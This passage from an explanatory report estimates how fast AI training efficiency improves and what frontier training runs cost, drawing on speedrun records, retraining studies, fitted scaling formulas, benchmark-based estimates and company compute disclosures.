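Most of the early gain came from needing less text. By early 2025, the record run took 3 minutes and used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the baseline. Time fell 15-fold and tokens nearly 14-fold, so the number of tokens processed per minute rose only slightly. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* similarly finds, more broadly, that savings in FLOPs track savings in time well and that other software improvements look relatively minor.

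METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from published papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas that entrants invented for the contest 1.6-fold. The first 20 records mostly came from adding known techniques, such as rotary position encoding, to an old recipe. One exception was Muon, an optimiser that changes how gradients turn into parameter updates. It cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Some records took little insight. One 9% gain came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks.

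In the contest's first eight months, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by catching up with existing knowledge. Between January 2025 and March 2026, they cut it from 3 minutes to 1.43, a rate of about 1.9-fold a year. The average over the whole contest, about 6.5-fold a year, therefore greatly overstates the pace of new discoveries. METR reports that two analyses going back to the original GPT-2 in 2019 both estimate that FLOP efficiency improved 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, although their totals differ widely. One found a 707-fold fall in running time on fixed hardware, and the other a 75-fold fall in cost.

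It's unclear how many of these techniques would help a large model. The contest's organisers scaled up the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, and the resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, about 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's reproduction. The small model's record at the time was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than its baseline, so most of the gain carried over to a model 12 times larger. The organisers acknowledge that some techniques probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

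In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A record run uses about 50 cents of chip time at the roughly $24 an hour that Karpathy paid for the same kind of machine, so a 1% saving would take almost half a million runs to cover the labour. The same saving would be worth $400,000 if it carried over to a run the size of GPT-4's, at an estimated $40 million. Finding efficiency gains therefore pays mainly for developers who spend a lot on training, and they first need to know whether a trick still works at scale.

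### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat project changes hardware, software and data all at once. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, for about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat scored higher than GPT-2 on Core, the average of 22 tasks that *DataComp-LM* uses, after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A later run took 2.76 hours, according to nanochat documentation on Mintlify, which would cut the cost to about $66.

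The price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, which explains only 2.7-fold of the total. The remaining 221-fold comes from faster chips, better software and better data, which together cut the number of chip-hours from 5,376 to 24. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) roughly divides the total into four factors. It assigns 6-fold to hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate that FLOPs per dollar rise 30% a year, 5-fold to improvements in the learning algorithm, and 2.5-fold to optimisations such as faster code and fuller use of the chips. The last 8-fold is assigned to data, as GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit and nanochat from FineWeb-Edu. The factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes chose them to fit, and he calls the exercise a sanity check.

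| Case | Hardware | Data | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 to March 2026 | Fixed | Fixed | 31× | 31× less time |
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Not counted | 12× | 3.7× | About 15× fewer FLOPs |
| nanochat against GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | About 6× | About 8× | About 12.5× | 600× lower cost |

Patel and Han's results cast some doubt on this division. Byrnes's estimates for data and the learning algorithm multiply to 40, while Patel and Han found a joint gain of about 15-fold. If that gain also held for nanochat, and hardware contributed 6-fold, optimisations would have to contribute 6.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold. That's possible, since Byrnes thinks optimisation can speed up a hastily written early program as much as 20-fold. But the two cases use different benchmarks and scales, and a filter that favours educational pages could easily help more on Core than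 on OLMES.

Optimisations are also the easiest category to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys a larger cluster on which this falls to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but the company's actual FLOPs have grown only in proportion to its chips. If it reports the 1.5-fold gain as algorithmic progress and also counts the full growth in chips, it counts the same computation twice. In the identity that splits effective compute into factors including algorithmic efficiency and FLOPs per dollar, these optimisations belong under FLOPs per dollar.

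Byrnes suspects that errors of this kind inflate the guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress runs at about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, whereas nanochat's gain is 600-fold even with cheaper hardware included. The comparison isn't decisive, because Amodei was describing the current rate at frontier companies, which have proprietary data and train at scales where some methods save far more. Nanochat shows only the cost of an old and modest capability, and the split of its gain between hardware, software and data is still a guess. Its code is public, so a researcher could test the data share by training the same model on text like GPT-2's.

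## Trends measured across published models

Retraining gives clean comparisons, but researchers have done it for only a few recipes, mostly in small runs. Other studies use the scores, training compute and release dates of existing models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. The estimates range from under twofold to 60-fold a year, but they cover different tasks and periods, and they don't all measure the same rate.

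### A line or a formula

The simpler method is to choose a score, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than every model before it. A line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date then gives the yearly fall. If the lowest compute used to reach the score was 10²³ FLOPs at the start of 2023 and 10²² at the start of 2025, compute fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

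The other method fits a formula to all the models at once to estimate how much performance improves with more compute, and how much it improves with a later date at the same compute. If being a year newer helps a model as much as 2.5 times the compute, algorithmic progress is 2.5-fold a year. With either method, a halving time of T months means that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

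The line method assumes little, but it often has only a handful of models per line, and its result depends on the chosen score. Fitting a formula averages over many scores, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the fit needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

### Image classifiers

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how many FLOPs it took to train image-recognition networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained public versions of later networks and found that EfficientNet, from 2019, reached this accuracy with 44 times fewer FLOPs than AlexNet. The FLOPs required halved every 16 months,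 a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

Most of the saving came from faster learning. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes over the data, and each pass took half as many FLOPs. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each took 2.6 times as many FLOPs, so it saved only 4.3-fold overall.

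The 44-fold figure depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have cut the measured gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later networks, which often raised their measured efficiency by two to four times. They consider the 44-fold figure an underestimate of progress because it leaves out AlexNet's own gain over the methods of 2011, which would have needed an unknown amount of compute to match it. In machine translation, they found that the compute needed fell much faster, 61-fold in three years.

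The measured rate of progress depends even more on the choice of target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the line method to ImageNet at several accuracy levels. For 60% accuracy on the first guess, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, equivalent to a 250,000-fold fall in a year. Early networks can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, but no realistic amount would get them to a hard one, so measuring against a hard target attributes nearly all the improvement to algorithms.

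Erdil and Besiroglu therefore preferred a formula. In it, the logarithm of effective compute is

constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

In the fitted formula, one year adds 0.159, the same as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave an average halving time of 9 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance (95% interval 3.6 to 25 months). This is equivalent to a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.4-fold to 10-fold. These estimates apply to image classifiers at the scales their developers chose.

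### Language models and the widening interval

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the formula method on text. They collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection, and had enough information to use about 230 of them, from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out its floor, and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

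L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is time in years, and p and q are the rates at which better methods increase the effective values of N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so at a fixed budget effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) a year.

They compared about 90 versions of this formula and chose one that predicted held-out models about as well as the best version but had fewer fitted parameters. In the preprint, it gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (rounded to "around 5 to 14 months" in the abstract).

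The published version kept a central figure of about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This wide range comes from pooling the results of many formulas, which gave a median of 7.5 months and a spread of 1.7 to 22.5. The preferred formula's new estimate was 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, so it had not become much less certain. The preprint's headline range allowed for noise in the data under one formula, while the published range also allows for doubt about which formula is right. The table converts both ranges to yearly rates and compounds them over nine years.

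| Halving time | Where it comes from | Fall per year | Fall over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Published version, fast end | 64× | 2 × 10¹⁶× |
| 5 months | Preprint, fast end | 5.3× | 3 million× |
| 8 months | Central figure | 2.8× | 12,000× |
| 14 months | Preprint, slow end | 1.8× | 210× |
| 22 months | Published version, slow end | 1.5× | 30× |

A rate of 64-fold a year cannot plausibly have held for nine years, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest estimates. The slowest estimates are harder to dismiss. A 30-fold saving in nine years would be only a little faster than Moore's law, which gives about 23-fold over the same time.

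The 22,000-fold total that other researchers often quote is the same kind of extrapolation, for 2014 to 2023, and corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. A halving time of 8.4 months would give 7,400-fold and one of 6.1 months about 210,000-fold, so the totals from the two versions' preferred formulas differ by a factor of almost 30. Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, though they would not expect one because few early researchers trained with very large amounts of compute. The retraining experiments suggest that part of the measured gain may reflect larger runs rather than newer ideas.

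Over the same years, physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one well-known model to another, averaging its contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Because their method measures loss on fixed texts, it misses most of the benefit of better data.

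### Benchmarks and the rate of catching up

Newer studies measure performance by benchmark scores, which are closer to what users want. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so a long trend requires linking several together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then modelled capability as

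C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, a year's improvement was worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times the compute.

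The results depend on k, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is estimated from 12 models. The estimate is 5-fold a year for the first Llama family, 4-fold for the second and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, with an overall range of 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the highest efficiency (b) instead of the highest capability raised the central rate to 9-fold (3 to 40). Models that set capability records are often large and aren't always the most efficient of their time.

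These figures exclude the distilled models that the researchers could identify, but a developer who only wants to match an existing model has no reason to exclude them. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute such a developer needs is falling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in December 2025. Scher applied the line method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen scores on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with record-low compute. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted.

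The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, a drop too fast to be explained by better algorithms. In the comments on Scher's post, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were unusually wasteful models and drove the result. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection.

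Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of its training compute and beat it on benchmarks. For this pair, the catch-up rate was roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and it costs more to run.

Scher expected 20-fold progress overall in the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Shah thought the method overstated progress but accepted that 3-fold a year was too low. They made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall by September 2026, at about 20-fold and 13-fold respectively.

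### Which rate each number describes

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Scher quotes a guess by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year, an update to the 1.7-fold that Hernandez and Brown had found. Amodei said most individual improvements are worth about 1.2-fold, some 2-fold and a rare few 10-fold. Scher also quotes OpenAI's estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. That is the price of running models, so it reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers as well as algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Scher also cites, found that prices for frontier models on the same benchmarks fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and that algorithms accounted for about 3-fold a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

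In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both language-model studies, gave a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Ho added that this guess might change from day to day.

| What falls | Period | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
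| Compute for a given accuracy on photographs | From 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Compute for a given loss on fixed texts, main training run only | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Compute for a given benchmark capability, record-setting models | Up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, most efficient models | Up to 2025 | 9× | 3–40× |
| Compute to catch up with an existing benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (for the next year) |
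| All training compute for a given capability (Ho's judgement) | 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| Compute or cost at a frontier company (Amodei's guess) | 2025 | 4× | None given |
| Price of running a model of given capability (OpenAI) | Recent years | 40× | None given |

Developers can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon last year's best model will become affordable. Distillation, synthetic text written by stronger models, and the knowledge that the result is possible all raise this rate. A company at the frontier has no stronger public model to copy, and the frontier rate depends on how much compute old methods would have needed to reach the new record. Nobody runs the old methods at that scale, so the frontier rate is always estimated by extrapolating a scaling curve. The catch-up rate needs no such extrapolation, but it would overstate how much further a fixed budget can push the frontier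 each year if distillation supplies much of the gain.

### Better laboratories and larger runs

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a problem with the formula method. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and each decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work.

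Suppose one laboratory trains on twice as much text as a rival and also has methods that make each token count double. Its loss will match what the rival would get with four times the text. A formula that accounts only for the difference in text will overstate the effect of data. Because datasets also grow every year, too much of the yearly improvement will then be attributed to data and too little to algorithms, so the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if better laboratories instead use less text because their methods let them compete without it.

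Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of algorithmic progress set at 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when the correlation was reversed. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill cautions against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

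To make a first guess at the actual error, Whitfill compared the formula's exponent on data, about 0.04, with the 0.37 from the controlled Chinchilla experiments. Taken at face value, the ninefold gap means that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate ninefold, and progress would be about 12% a year instead of 2.8-fold. Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

The ninefold figure is probably much too large, because the two exponents come from different kinds of formula. The Chinchilla formula includes a minimum loss, or floor, and its exponent describes only the loss above it. Ho and colleagues left out the floor, so their exponent describes the whole loss, which falls much more slowly. In the refitted Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, raising parameters and tokens 32-fold each lowers the loss from 2.31 to 1.96. A formula without a floor would need an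 exponent of about 0.05 to match that drop, close to the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues found. Leaving out the floor shrinks the exponent and the measured effect of the date in about the same proportion, so their ratio, which is the rate of progress, barely changes. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor made little practical difference to their halving times.

Whitfill's general point still holds after this calculation and applies to nearly every estimate from published models, but it doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low. The Rosetta Stone method removes part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute within model families that share a training recipe, but it relies on only three families. Retraining experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the compute.

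### Gains from new chips

Byrnes objects to Amodei's fourfold figure. Besides the example of engineers restoring a cluster's lost speed, Byrnes describes a company buying chips that can do fast arithmetic on less precise numbers. Its staff adapt the training program so that the model learns almost as well with these numbers, and costs fall 1.3-fold. If the company calls this algorithmic progress, a forecaster who also counts the chips' higher FLOPs per dollar counts the same saving twice and records a 1.7-fold gain (1.3 × 1.3) instead of 1.3-fold.

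Amodei's wording gives the objection some support. He said the older 1.7-fold rate "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account" before guessing fourfold, which suggests that his guess does. If it includes the whole yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI has estimated at 1.3-fold over the longer run and 1.49-fold since 2023, the remaining gain from algorithms and data is 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold, close to the central figure of Ho and colleagues. Amodei never published a breakdown, so the match may be a coincidence.

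The objection doesn't apply to Ho and colleagues' own estimate, which uses parameter and token counts and would be the same on any chip. Byrnes instead objects that this estimate depends on the scale of the runs. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. This figure excludes gains from better data, which every benchmark-based estimate includes.

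### Training after the main run, and tuning to the test

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run on text, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. It produced the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024. Ho estimates that the first of these improved as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with roughly 10 times the compute. Estimates based on loss exclude these gains. Estimates based on benchmarks include them but usually leave out the compute used in post-training, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

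Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% of the main run's compute for most models in the data, so including it would change little. Grok 4 is an exception because its post-training used a lot of compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well a month later with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 240 million, and Ho doubts that the drop reflects real progress in software. Reasoning models also shift compute from training to use, because they write thousands of extra words per answer. Scher thinks this matters little when the question is whether someone can do something dangerous at all. Shah replied that it matters for ordinary commercial tasks, which is right because a company that spends less on training but more on each answer may save nothing.

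Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. Both make new models look better relative to older ones that weren't tuned to the same tests. Ho argues for lowering the estimates only slightly in response, because models carry much of their skill over to new tasks. Scher's index has the same bias by design, since several of its tests measure skills that nobody was training for two years earlier.

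Ho's main argument that efficiency improves several-fold a year is that methods with different weaknesses all give rates in that range, including a separate statistical study co-written by Whitfill, whose estimate was threefold with a range of 2 to 40. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these studies use overlapping data and all but a few miss the effect of scale. Ho also compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on the MMLU exam, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. MMLU is one of the tests on which better-filtered text helps most, so the rate could easily be lower for other skills.

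## Spending records compared with efficiency gains

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so researchers estimate it from chips, running times and prices. Company accounts now provide better evidence. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese model developers, published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic's figures became public in September through its share-sale prospectus.

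### How researchers estimate the cost of a run

Training cost estimates start from chip-hours. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion. The geometric mean of these two totals is about $390 million.

If researchers know only the FLOPs, they have to work out the chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

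cost = FLOPs / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training program uses. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main training run and less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing answers. At 25%, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs then takes 112 million chip-hours, which cost $225 million at $2 each. Across the full ranges for utilisation and price, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million.

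The ownership method charges a run for the value its chips lose. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, so a $30,000 chip represents about $60,500 of equipment. If training starts a year after the chip came out, the equipment is worth 72% of that, or $43,800. It then loses 32% of its worth per year, or $1.61 per chip-hour. The 112 million chip-hours therefore cost $181 million, and adding electricity at the average share Cottier and colleagues found brings the total to about $200 million.

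In one breakdown of hardware and energy costs, chips account for 44% on average, other server parts for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%. The breakdown leaves out the data-centre building, its staff and training data purchases.

Staff costs require more guesswork. Cottier and colleagues took the number of people credited on a model, assumed that a typical contributor gave 20% of their working time, and valued a full-time year at a median of $330,000 including shares. For GPT-4's 284 credited contributors, this gives the equivalent of 57 full-time people and a cost of about $19 million a year. Across four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), staff made up 29–49% of the full development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff share was lower in the accounts of the two Chinese companies. In figures that Epoch AI compiled for 2025, staff made up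 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's, while compute of all kinds made up about 60% at both.

### How fast frontier runs have become more expensive

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each trained in one of the ten largest runs of its time. The ownership cost of these runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Growth was 2.5-fold a year when measured by cloud rental prices or by the cost of buying the hardware outright. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to guess, growth was about threefold a year. They projected that the most expensive announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

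Epoch AI has since extended the list of models to July 2025. The table shows some of the largest, with costs in 2023 dollars. The last column is FLOPs divided by cost.

| Model | Release | Training FLOPs | Cost | FLOPs per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
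| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

If the record training cost had kept growing at the older rate of 2.4-fold a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about $300 million by July 2025. Grok 4 cost more than that. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the annual growth rates were 4.2-fold for training compute, 2.9-fold for cost and 1.4-fold for FLOPs per dollar. Gemini Ultra looks cheap because Google pays roughly production cost for its own chips.

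The newest dashboard figure, 3.5-fold a year, is higher than either of these rates. The 2.4-fold trend covers all kinds of models since 2016, whereas the dashboard's compute trend covers frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that compute for those language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six.

It is unclear whether the 3.5-fold rate still holds. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, a record run would cost about $2.9 billion by December 2026 at that rate, and $1.7 billion at the 2.4-fold rate. No public estimate comes near either figure. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, on data up to July 2026. Secrecy is part of the reason, because estimates for closed models have become scarce since early 2025. But some runs also shrank.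 OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, after raising it about 100-fold with each earlier generation. Epoch AI still expects growth in training compute to resume because companies kept building data centres.

FLOPs per dollar has also grown unevenly. It has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). According to Epoch AI, it rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These figures use purchase prices, and developers who rent may do worse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so someone renting the same chips as before got fewer FLOPs per dollar.

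### Experiments, final runs and users

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at the two Chinese companies, although each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI.

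| Company and period | R&D, share of all compute spending | Final runs, share of R&D compute | Serving users, share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | 26% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 22.6% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 12.3% | 5% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Not public | At most 34% |

For the Chinese companies, the share for final runs covers a slightly different 12 months. The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimated the split from the company's prospectus. Of $8.95 billion in compute spending, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free use. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Its own use of Claude isn't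 a training cost, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between the three.

MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The shares measure dollars, not FLOPs. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

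These records suggest a higher overhead than Cottier and colleagues assumed when they put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. At OpenAI, R&D compute cost ten times as much as the final runs. The two ratios aren't quite comparable, because a company's R&D budget also pays for work on future models, but the larger one is the relevant one for budgeting a whole company rather than one model.

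### Why capital spending isn't training cost

The largest AI-related sums in the news are the capital budgets of the big technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion. City AM's *Big Tech results* gives a range of $125 billion to $145 billion for Meta, and Fortune reported in October that Microsoft plans about $170 billion. These plans total $710 billion to $740 billion, 1.7 to 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

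This money buys assets that last for years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. A training run uses up only part of a data centre's value, about a twentieth in GPT-4's case. Some of the money is also not for AI, since Amazon's chief executive said only that most of the company's budget would be.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, image and video generators, scientific models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies.

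These shares give a rough upper estimate for final runs. If five laboratories used half of the world's AI compute, devoted two thirds of that to R&D and used 10% to 23% of their R&D compute for final runs, those runs would take up about 3% to 8% of the world's AI compute. The shares come from different companies and years, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. Adding capital spending to developers' compute bills would count some money twice. For example, the rent Anthropic pays Amazon for chips partly covers what Amazon paid for them.

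### What an efficiency gain costs to find

The same R&D budget funds the research that produces efficiency gains. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and those for FlashAttention took 6.2 × 10²⁰. At the FLOPs per dollar of Grok 4's training run, they would cost $40 and $620.

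Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no FLOPs to develop, mostly because they speed up a calculation without changing its result, so nobody has to train a full model to check them. They can still require many chips. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's data over a cluster, on hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second, about 600 times the capacity used for the Transformer. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to the compute of GPT-2's training run could have developed about half of the 36.

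Compute per technique is rising 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of the published experiments has roughly doubled annually. On this trend, a typical technique in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOPs, or about $1 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. A 1.2-fold efficiency gain on a $500 million training run would save $83 million.

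These are the costs of published successes. Barnett leaves out failed experiments, most tests at larger scale and everything closed laboratories did in private. Epoch AI says experiments dominate laboratories' budgets because it takes so much compute to test whether an algorithm still works in larger runs. OpenAI's figures for 2024 give a ceiling on the cost of finding efficiency gains, since its R&D compute other than final runs cost about $4.5 billion. If all of that had gone on finding efficiency gains, it would have paid for itself within the year only if the gains had cut the cost of final runs tenfold, from $5 billion to the $500 million OpenAI spent. But much of the money bought other things, such as synthetic data and unreleased models, and a good technique keeps saving compute in later and larger runs.

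### Falling prices for using models

The price of running a finished model is separate from training costs and has fallen much faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given benchmark result falls about 13-fold a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the estimate tracks the lowest cost of answering a question on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with a model that gets at least 81.25% right. The data begin in 2023, and Epoch AI extrapolated to earlier years.

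Other measures give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites one study in which the price of a token at a fixed performance level falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Another found that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one.

None of these rates can be used to measure training efficiency. Training a smaller model for longer lowers the price of using it but raises the cost of training, and prices also include a profit margin that can change quickly. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Its serving cost per dollar of revenue fell about sixfold, partly because of a chip shortage and better software.

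### Does efficiency offset the cost of a fixed result?

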